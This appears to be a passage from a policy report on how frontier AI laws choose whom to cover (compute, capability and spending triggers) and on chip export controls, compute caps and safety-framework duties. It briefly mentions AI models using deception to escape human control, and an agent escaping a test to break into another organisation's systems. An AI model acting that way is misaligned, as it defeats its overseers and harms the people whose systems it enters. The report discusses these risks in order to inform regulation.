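Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that legislators could answer all of these questions, but they worry that the answers would have to be precise, would soon go out of date and might differ between states. Developers near the threshold would also have reason to choose whichever method gave the lowest total. Toner and Fist compare this with the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to break large transactions into smaller ones.

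### How a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing power. If efficiency improves threefold each year, an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 3.3 × 10^25 in one year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two. A new model with that ability would then be far below the American threshold and only just above the European one. A year later, a new model with the same ability would be below both.

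Estimates of the yearly gain in compute efficiency differ widely, partly because they depend on which abilities researchers measure and whether they include improvements from post-training. An ability that first required 10^26 FLOP would require 2.5 × 10^25 two years later if efficiency doubled each year, but only 10^24, a tenth of the European threshold, if it rose tenfold each year. A legislator who wanted a compute threshold to track a fixed level of ability would therefore have to lower it often, without knowing exactly how far.

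Meanwhile, computing power is getting cheaper and companies are spending more on it, so more models cross any fixed threshold. JD Supra cites a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, if current trends continue. The threshold can therefore miss efficient models with dangerous abilities while including many larger ones no longer near the frontier.

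The drafters of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, tried a remedy for each problem. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and models likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The performance test would have covered later models that needed less compute to match that performance. The final version dropped this test and added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million, which would have excluded models that had become cheap to train. The two remedies are hard to combine, since a model that reaches frontier ability with little compute will often be cheap to train.

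Another remedy is to let an agency update the threshold. The European Commission can amend the EU's figure. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year and make recommendations. ARI wants a federal regulator to follow a fixed schedule for reviewing and adjusting the threshold ARI proposes. The FRONTIER Act would require a review at least every two years, but the responsible official could only raise the thresholds. That would help if too many ordinary models exceeded them, but if dangerous abilities became possible with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to lower them.

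Even an up-to-date compute threshold reflects only one contributor to risk. It doesn't account for how widely people use a model, and different kinds of model need very different amounts of computing power. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, partly allowed for these differences by setting a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should not use training compute alone, and that it may work best as an easy-to-apply first filter for finding models that need closer review. The threshold could then be low, because a low-risk model that crossed it would face only an assessment.

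### Measured capability

A capability trigger applies to a model because of what it can do. Besides its compute thresholds, Executive Order 14110 had a broader definition based on high performance at tasks that pose a serious security risk. Its examples were helping non-experts make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and using deception to escape human control. Safeguards that kept users from using these abilities did not exempt a model. Model V would plausibly have met the definition because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, whether its training took 9 × 10^25 operations or 1.1 × 10^26.

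A capability trigger is closer to what people fear, and it can apply to a small model that a compute threshold would miss. But nobody can apply it until someone has tested the model. A developer can't reasonably follow special rules for handling training data or guarding the weights during training if it learns only afterward that the rules applied. Such a trigger also gives developers the incentive, noted earlier, to avoid looking for dangerous abilities.

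Choosing the tests is also a problem. Bommasani and colleagues consider risk evaluations a promising basis for deciding which models safety rules cover, but they ask which evaluations are trustworthy enough to use in law. They suggest that testing by government institutes and the risk thresholds in developers' own safety frameworks could eventually lead to agreement. Ball and Ramakrishnan would consider placing requirements on any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous abilities, but they urge caution while experts still dispute what counts as evidence. ARI wants the regulator it proposes to eventually adopt a workable definition based on capabilities, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body.

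The EU already combines the two approaches. Its legal category depends on whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", and using more than 10^25 FLOP in training only creates a presumption that it does. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It may consider benchmark results, the size of the model and its training data, and how many people use it, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A distilled model or a small reasoning model could therefore fall under the European rules even if its training compute was low.

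*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* doubts that this flexibility will matter much in practice. The EU's AI Office has limited staff and cannot evaluate every general-purpose model, so it may rely on the numerical threshold and what it already knows about a few leading companies. This approach would work less well if many more companies produced frontier models. The number of users also becomes known only after release, and the developer of an open-weight model may never know it.

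### Money spent or earned

Legislators can understand a company's finances more easily than its training methods. Revenue gives some indication of whether a company can afford to comply, but spending on AI is a better indication of what it may be building.

The FRONTIER Act sets thresholds for both models and companies. A "large frontier developer" must have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Together with its affiliates, it must also have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a "very large frontier developer", those figures rise to more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. The lower spending threshold averages about $333 million a year, so the lower tier could apply to companies that spend far less than the biggest spenders.

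A start-up could raise $6 billion from investors, spend $2 billion a year developing AI, train models above 10^26 FLOP, use them for its own research and sell nothing. Because it has no revenue, it would not be a large frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act. It would also fall outside California's upper tier, which requires more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, so it would not have to publish a safety framework. Yet it could pose all the risks of theft and internal deployment that are the main reasons to regulate before release.

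Adding a spending test as an alternative to the revenue test would solve this. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a framework that Anthropic published in June 2026. It would apply to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million *or* whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The start-up would meet this spending test and ARI's, which requires only $100 million a year in training costs alongside the compute threshold. Revenue could still be a sensible basis for deciding which audits or fees a company can afford, but low revenue seems a poor reason to exempt a heavily funded developer from the main safety duties.

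### Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for covering developers

Training compute at least partly determines which models or companies are covered under all of the rules above, except Executive Order 14110's broader definition and the EU's power of designation. Ball and Ramakrishnan would prefer to stop using compute and cover large developers directly. Their main example is o1-mini. Many people had predicted that OpenAI's next frontier model would be much larger than GPT-4. Instead, the company released o1 and this smaller version of it, which outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

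SB 1047 would almost certainly not have applied to o1-mini. A Microsoft research paper put the model at about 100 billion parameters, though Ball and Ramakrishnan caution that this figure could be wrong. If it is right and the model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, slightly below even the European threshold. A few months later, OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding.

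Training compute is a poor guide to such models for two reasons. One is reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for successful answers. Many in the industry expect new forms of it to produce large gains with much less computing power than pre-training needs. The other is reasoning at run time, which makes a model's ability depend partly on how much computing power is used to run it. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown claimed in a 2024 lecture that reasoning was comparable to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. Even if he overstated the gain, a much smaller one would make a threshold based on training compute unreliable.

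Developers can also run dozens or hundreds of small models together on one task. Each may have taken little computing power to train, but that is a poor measure of what the group can do. Similarly, a powerful agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology could work with a weaker model that has it. Regulators who assess each model separately could miss the risk of combining them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore propose a trigger based on a developer's total spending on AI research or computing power, with duties that cover all its risky activities. They think frontier developers are more like banks than drugs. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so American law can regulate drugs product by product. But a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, and the law regulates many banks as institutions. Frontier developers, they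 argue, keep changing their models, and a fault in one system can spread to others. For example, a developer might use a badly aligned model to train its successor or to monitor the developer's own security.

Covering the company would also avoid disputes about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and update their systems. If the law required a report for each new model, companies and regulators would have to decide which updates qualified. If it covered the company instead, a developer would report at regular intervals on major new abilities in any of its systems, and would file additional reports between those dates when it made a decision likely to increase those abilities substantially.

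A spending threshold is a good answer to the counting problems, but it can go out of date too. If developers each year need a third of the computing power they needed the year before to reach the same ability, they will also need less money. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the threshold to need updating, but less often than a compute threshold would, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. That seems plausible for identifying the companies at the frontier as it moves, but less so for identifying everyone who has a model above a fixed level of danger.

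A company-based rule also needs to define clearly which companies it covers. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework for a National AI Charter Act would require every AI company to obtain a public charter, with approval from Congress for those worth $1 billion or more. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out that the framework does not define "AI company". Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording is narrower, covering only spending on models intended to have broad, human-like intellectual ability.

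### Small firms, restructuring and copied models

A few weeks before Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote, Bommasani and colleagues advised against generic thresholds based on the developer. They note that the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a small company can build an influential and potentially risky model. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI might also look small by number of employees, while the law could cover a huge company in another industry just for experimenting with AI.

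The two positions are closer than they look, because the warning is about customary measures such as headcount, while Ball and Ramakrishnan would count only spending on advanced AI. Their measure would include a frontier developer with few employees and leave out a large retailer trying a chatbot. But it might miss a future company like DeepSeek if that company could build a frontier model for less than $1 billion a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan see excluding smaller companies as mostly a benefit, because it protects start-ups and lets a government with few experts concentrate on the leading developers. Whether that benefit is worth the risk depends on how far behind the leaders the excluded companies are and how dangerous the leaders' models have become.

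A large developer might also try to split its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with such tricks. Courts can disregard the legal separation between related companies when someone abuses it, and banking regulators ask whether firms are under common control. Frontier developers are so few that an artificial split would be easy to spot. California's law and the FRONTIER Act already count affiliates' revenue, and the FRONTIER Act also counts their spending. This answer seems sufficient for subsidiaries, but less so for truly independent companies that share the cost of a model.

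Copying is harder for the rules to cover. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a more capable one, which can give the smaller model some of the same abilities at much lower cost. With an open-weight model, a company can start from the finished weights and pay only for its own changes. Both approaches can cost far less than $1 billion.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the more general problem of dangerous abilities spreading to models well behind the frontier. They accept that regulating the largest developers would then not be enough, but argue that it would still be necessary because the newest models would have risks of their own. If a manageable number of companies produced the dangerous models behind the frontier, a second company-based regime might cover them. If the models spread further, governments might consider strict limits on possessing or using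 them, but such limits would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close international cooperation. They are more confident about investing heavily in the resilience of critical infrastructure, probably with frontier models helping to defend it, but admit they have no very good answer to the wider problem.

Compute thresholds also work poorly for copied models. A distilled model may take little computing power to train. SB 1047's final text applied to a fine-tuned version of another developer's model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Someone who cheaply removed an open model's safeguards would not have met those conditions. A capability trigger could apply to the altered model, but only if someone found and tested it. Whichever trigger a government chooses, copying is therefore a reason to put strong duties on the original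 developer, who decides whether to publish the weights.

### The triggers in force and proposed

The table shows how the main rules and proposals would apply to two invented cases. One is Model V, with a total of 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The other is the start-up that spends $2 billion a year, uses more than 10^26 FLOP for training and has no revenue.

| Rule or proposal | Trigger | Model V's developer | Start-up without revenue |
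|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Inside | Probably outside until it markets a model |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Above 10^26 FLOP; upper tier also needs revenue above $500 million | Outside | Lower tier only |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 | Above 10^26 FLOP; "large" tier also needs revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months | Outside | Frontier developer, but not a large one |
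| ARI's blueprint | At least 10^26 FLOP and $100 million a year on training | Outside, unless another of its models reaches the line | Inside, if at least $100 million goes on training |
| Anthropic's framework | Very large models, plus AI revenue above $500 million or research spending above $1 billion a year | Depends on the definition of "very large" | Inside, if its models are "very large" |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording | More than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development | Depends on its budget, whatever Model V's size | Inside |

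For California and the FRONTIER Act, Model V's developer would also be inside if it had trained a different model above the line.

Tam reports in *United States* that New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and that Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028. Tam advises companies to check whether each law covers their existing operations.

Congress has not settled on a federal test for which models and companies to cover. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and that by early December 2026 there were two serious competing bills, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so a developer could have to apply a federal definition alongside several state ones, and possibly the EU's.

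## What can control of computing power achieve?

Most of these laws and bills measure computing power to decide whom they cover. Governments can also use it to enforce rules, because a company that wants to train a frontier model must obtain thousands of specialised chips. Officials who know where those chips are know roughly who could train such a model. If they can also withhold the chips, they can stop some companies from training one.

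### Why chips are easier to control than software

Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name four properties that make chips a workable point of control. First, large clusters of chips are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, uses more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and the data centres that hold such clusters need permits and large power connections. Second, chips are excludable, because whoever holds one can disconnect other users. Third, computing power is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up how fast each one runs. Fourth, few companies make chips. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the vast majority of AI chips, and that the machines needed to etch them come only from the Dutch company ASML.

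The other ingredients of AI are much harder to control than computing power. Anyone can copy an algorithm once it is public, and the American government failed in the 1970s when it tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. Skilled researchers are hard to count or compare, and civil liberties limit a government's control over where they work.

But the models themselves don't have these properties. A satellite image can reveal a data centre without showing whether the chips inside are training a model, answering customers' questions or doing something unrelated to AI. Most AI computing power goes to running existing models. An owner might also hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, although Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden this way. Controlling chips also achieves much less once a model has been trained, because running one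 copy may take only a few dozen chips and a thief who steals the weights doesn't have to repeat the training.

### Reports and customer checks

The lightest form of control is a duty to report. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required American companies to tell the government about planned training runs above 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. Companies also had to report the location of any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. An H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so such a cluster would contain about 100,000 of them. At full speed it would reach 10^26 operations in just under 12 days, though real training runs are slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

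Before the order, officials usually learned about a new model when the public did. Reports give them time to ask questions, but don't stop anything by themselves, and developers can leave training runs out of them. Sastry and colleagues also warn that a government file on every large cluster and training run could become a prime target for spies.

Cloud providers can check some of what developers report. Many developers rent their chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate that market outside China. A provider knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, so it can notice a large training run that nobody reported, and it can refuse service. The 2023 order relied on cloud providers when it extended its reporting rules to foreign customers who rented enough computing power to train a model above the threshold.

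A provider does not normally know what its customer is computing. In the Model V example, the provider could have identified the developer but could not have discovered that the model was good at finding software flaws. Customers can also divide a job among several providers or rent through a front company. Google, Amazon and Meta own their data centres, so no independent provider can check on them.

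*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes one way to check on chip owners. An auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to chips chosen at random. If a chip answers late, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

### Checking where a chip is

A chip can also help to prove where it is. A station at a known location sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with a secret key it holds, and the station times the exchange. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the challenge being sent, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, and the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the station. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. Using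 several stations can narrow down the position.

This would reveal that someone had moved a chip to a forbidden country. To stop its use there, a government would need another feature, such as a chip that works only while it keeps receiving signed permission. Aguirre and Belfield both discuss this, as well as limits on which chips can connect to each other, which would prevent smugglers from assembling a large cluster.

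Location checks can't show who is using a chip remotely. A chip verified to be in Malaysia may be doing all its work for a company in Beijing. Chips sold before these checks existed may not support them.

Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for government audits. This makes it harder to claim that tracking is impossible, but it doesn't show that the software would work against an owner determined to trick it.

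### Export controls and their record

Export controls have been enforced for longer than any other form of compute governance. In October 2022 the United States banned sales of the most important AI chips to Chinese organisations and restricted the equipment for making them, then tightened the rules a year later. It aimed to slow a rival's technology, particularly its military technology. The controls affect who can train a powerful model but don't require anyone to train it safely.

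Export controls also depend on what the government in power wants. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon now classes both companies as Chinese military companies. But by May suppliers had not delivered any of these chips, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China. The approvals are therefore evidence of how far the policy had loosened, but not of how much computing power China gained.

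Slow enforcement can give smugglers time to move many chips. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues cite *New York Times* reporting that US Commerce Department agents investigated the company for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may sell to them. The listing came about a year after the case went to the Justice Department, and it doesn't settle whether the allegations are true.

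But Chinese companies didn't necessarily need smugglers. A 2023 rule prohibited exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China, but it didn't say whether renting out the chips' computing power counted. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and data centres there rented computing power to Chinese customers.

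In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued a rule against this practice, effective 19 November. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another listed country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 H100s according to a TechCrunch calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

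That is a small number of chips by the standards of frontier training. Even at full speed, 750 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. It is also far fewer than the earlier approvals allowed. Tencent's 150,000 chips would be 200 times the rental threshold if they were all H200s.

The rule places much of the work on suppliers. They must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers' ownership. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if the data centre withholds this information, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. Chips already installed abroad can also fall under the rule. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule counts capacity across "linked data centers" that share work, so an operator can't avoid the threshold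 simply by spreading one customer's job across several connected buildings.

Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that officials will consider licence applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. The rule also repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had never enforced. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the repeal removes a worldwide licensing requirement for advanced chips and a control on the export of model weights. Exporters now need a licence to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has American headquarters. Many shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need one.

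Courts may have to decide whether BIS has the power to do all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the agency had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it authority over remote access. The agency now says the 2023 rule prohibited these rentals all along. The House has passed the bill, which would give the control a firmer legal basis if enacted.

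Congress may soon go further. Eastland reported in early December 2026, citing people familiar with private negotiations, that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and aims to stop Chinese AI companies from using such chips remotely. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a slightly earlier text as making it permanent.
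- The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would further restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China. Companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines already there.

None of this was law in early December. The House passed its own version of the defence bill in July by 219 votes to 206 (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*), but that version had no comparable chip provisions (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Both chambers would therefore have to pass a compromise text, and the president would have to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the chances look good, although Nvidia and the White House got a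 similar chip measure removed from the bill in 2025.

### Aguirre's caps on total compute

Export controls restrict particular buyers. Aguirre, a physicist, would instead restrict everyone, by limiting how much computing power can go into any one AI system. His aim is to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which he thinks nobody could control. (Whether governments should forbid such systems is a separate question from whether a compute cap would work.)

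He proposes two adjustable limits. The total computation used to produce any model's output, including its training, could not exceed 10^27 operations, more than any system had used as of March 2025. A running system could not exceed 10^20 operations per second. Connected models would count as one system under the second limit, so a developer could not avoid it by dividing the work among many copies.

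Below the caps, developers would report their computing totals to a regulator for any model above 10^25 operations or 10^18 operations per second. They would begin with good-faith estimates every quarter and eventually attach a cryptographic proof of the totals to each output. Chips could enforce the caps directly, for example by connecting only to other approved chips, which limits the size of a cluster, or by running only a fixed number of operations before they need new permission.

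The caps would not address most of today's worries. Model V was trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, far below the first limit. It needs about 2 × 10^12 operations to write a token, so the second limit would allow it to write 50 million tokens a second as one connected system. The break-in at the hospitals could still happen. Aguirre acknowledges that the caps are blunt and probably would not prevent even human-level AI capable of serious harm, so he also proposes liability and licensing.

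For superintelligence, the case for caps depends on two empirical claims. One is that extreme ability requires extreme amounts of computing power. Efficiency gains would weaken a cap, as they weaken the thresholds in existing laws. If frontier models became more efficient at the rate Aguirre cites for image recognition, 2.5-fold a year, the cap would have to fall about a hundredfold in five years. He expects caps to become harder to maintain over the next decade and values them mainly as a way to gain time.

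The other claim is that the major powers would agree. Aguirre thinks that at least the United States and China must each decide independently not to build superintelligence, and then sign an agreement with strong verification. The concentrated supply chain would make such an agreement easier to check but would not replace it. China was already making fairly advanced chips for Huawei phones by 2023, and chips from a fully Chinese supply chain would contain only the controls that China chose to include.

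### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield proposes a set of institutions, starting within each country with a regime for regulating large training runs. Before a run, companies would initially have to notify the government and assess the risks, and they might later need approval. They would also have to improve security. Belfield says that in 2024 no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. That level is likely to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Auditors would check how the largest data centres were being used, and regulators might eventually decide whether a company could release a model. A company that refused to take part would not be allowed to accumulate enough chips for a frontier run.

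The second is an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities and promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy. The AI agency would set safety standards, monitor whether countries and companies followed them, and help spread the benefits of frontier AI. It would begin with shared testing by government institutes and move towards inspecting data centres. Belfield expects this to take a long time, since the IAEA took 13 years after its founding to agree its model inspection rules.

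Members of a Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant, which would give countries a reason to join. Members would start with a registry of chips, and reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to compile it. They would later add random audits and security features built into the chips. Belfield argues that excluded countries could not rely on a stockpile for long because new chips quickly make old ones uncompetitive.

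The last institution he considers is a project in which the United States, its allies and leading companies would carry out frontier training runs together. He compares it with the F-35 fighter programme, including its notorious delays and cost overruns. He ranks it against private and purely national projects on seven qualities and puts it first on five, including safety and legitimacy. It comes second to a national project on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and he presents them as a contribution to an unresolved debate.

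Belfield's plan built on the 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked four months after the paper appeared. Chip tracking and checks on cloud customers have since moved closer to what Belfield described. But the American measures of late 2026 depend on where a customer has its headquarters, not on how safely it develops AI. The Secure Chips Agreement would use many of the same mechanisms to reward safety rules, and a country could regain access by adopting them.

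Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. Such an agency could assure its members that none of them was cutting corners. It could not verify the kind of worldwide cap Aguirre wants, so his proposal needs wider international agreement than Belfield's.

| Instrument | Countries it needs | What it misses at that scope |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of training runs | One country that hosts frontier developers | Runs in other countries |
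| Customer checks | The United States for the largest cloud providers; other hosts to stop customers from moving | Companies that own their chips |
| Location verification | The United States, whose companies design most of the chips | Older chips and chips designed elsewhere |
| Export controls | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Smuggled chips and China's own |
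| Caps on total compute | At least the United States and China, then other countries with large data centres | Secret clusters and more efficient methods |
| International agency | A group of allies to begin; all major AI powers for worldwide assurance | Non-members |

### Efficiency, distributed training and run-time computing

These instruments all become less effective as developers learn to get more from less computing power. Belfield says his scenarios would be much less compelling if scaling stopped working, if algorithms improved significantly or if companies learned to train models across scattered sites. In 2024 he thought a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations, 200 times Aguirre's cap, would be possible by 2030. Control of chips would be powerful if progress comes mainly from runs of that size, but officials would be monitoring the wrong thing if it comes from better training of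 small models, as OpenAI's o1-mini suggested it sometimes does.

Greater efficiency also helps the companies with the most chips, which can use the same methods on a larger scale. Export controls might therefore preserve a country's lead even though its rivals eventually gain any given ability. That would partly reassure a government worried about competition, but not one worried that a particular ability, such as designing a biological weapon, will become available to everyone.

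Spreading training over many data centres would make large runs harder to detect. To address this, the November rule counts linked sites together. Chips that connect only to approved neighbours would also make a secret network harder to assemble. Both measures work best when the sites belong to known companies and use controlled chips. They would do little to stop a network of ordinary consumer hardware from training a frontier model, if that ever became possible.

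Thresholds based on training compute miss abilities a developer gains by using more computing power to run a model. Controls on hardware handle this better, because a chip counts towards the November rule's limit whether it trains a model or runs one, and Aguirre's speed limit applies to running systems. A small group with a stolen or open-weight model and a few dozen chips would still escape both limits.

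### Privacy, power and harmless uses

Monitoring chips could mean monitoring what companies and people do with them. Aguirre replies that inspectors would need only measurements of use, with no access to data or models, and that the monitoring software could be open for anyone to examine. But an inspector who sees only how much chips are used cannot distinguish a forbidden training run from a permitted one of the same size. This kind of monitoring suits caps on the amount of computation, because the inspector only has to add up operations, but rules about what a company trains would require much closer inspection.

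A government able to switch off chips would also have great power over its economy and over other countries. Aguirre admits that his scheme looks a lot like nationalising computation, although he prefers it to governments taking over the most powerful AI itself. He suggests requiring signatures from several independent authorities before a chip can run, so that none has full control. This would protect against one government abusing its power but would also give each authority a veto.

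Licences for large amounts of computing power might protect established companies from competition or let them capture their regulator. Belfield recognises that critics could accuse his chips agreement, like the nuclear treaty it copies, of permanently dividing countries into those that may have a technology and those that may not. He answers that current export controls already create this division and offer China no way out of it. The comparison is fair, but it would not persuade a country such as Saudi Arabia to accept safety standards written by others in order to buy chips.

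Finally, the same chips do much harmless and useful work. Belfield cites an estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so the controls need not affect phones or ordinary computers. The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products. Many valuable AI systems need little computing power. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4.

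These exemptions don't help a hospital or university in a restricted country that needs a large general-purpose model, and customer checks impose costs on every data centre that has to prove it is not serving a forbidden client. The burden could also spread, because a fixed limit on operations per second applies to smaller and smaller clusters as chips get faster. Aguirre warns that it could eventually apply to single processors. Regulators could raise the limit to spare ordinary users, but by then more efficient algorithms might be a reason to lower it.

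## How can a developer's safety practices be regulated and checked?

Chip controls can limit who trains a frontier model, but a company with plenty of chips may still guard its weights badly or misread its own test results. To address this, most frontier laws require the developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The developer must also report serious incidents, and under some laws an outsider checks its work. The meat processors that Coglianese and Lazer describe worked under the same kind of rule, in which the company chose its controls and inspectors enforced them.

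### What developers must write and report

California's SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to explain how the company decides which abilities are dangerous, tests for them, responds when it finds them and protects its model weights from theft. The company must review the framework every year and, with each new frontier model, publish a report on the model's intended uses and the company's risk assessments. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

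New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027 but shortens the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours. Illinois' SB 315 also requires a yearly outside audit, starting in 2028. A similar Utah bill, HB 286, failed in the state senate in 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The European Union relies on a code of practice for general-purpose models, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties are binding, and the code gives developers a recognised way to show that they meet them. Developers that sign the safety chapter agree to send their framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, while the public may see only summaries. They also agree to send a first report on an incident within two to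 15 days, depending on the harm, and to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified evaluators.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make most of the Californian duties federal. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks and would review them every year. Large developers would also have to register and pay a fee before developing or operating a frontier model. Registration would not be a licence, because the official could not refuse it on safety grounds.

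The federal bill counts any loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident, whereas California counts one only if it causes death or injury. The bill does not define the term, but it would plausibly cover an agent that escapes from a test and breaks into another company's systems. OpenAI took about a month to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, whereas the bill would have required a report within 72 hours of its discovery. But that report would have gone to the Commerce Department, and the bill does not require a developer to tell the organisation its model broke into.

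Penalties differ far more than duties. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company in its upper tier. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the governor's office when the governor signed the law in December 2025. The FRONTIER Act also sets $1 million per violation but counts each day separately, so a company that ignored a duty for 100 days could owe $100 million. In Europe, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in sales could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The European duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later.

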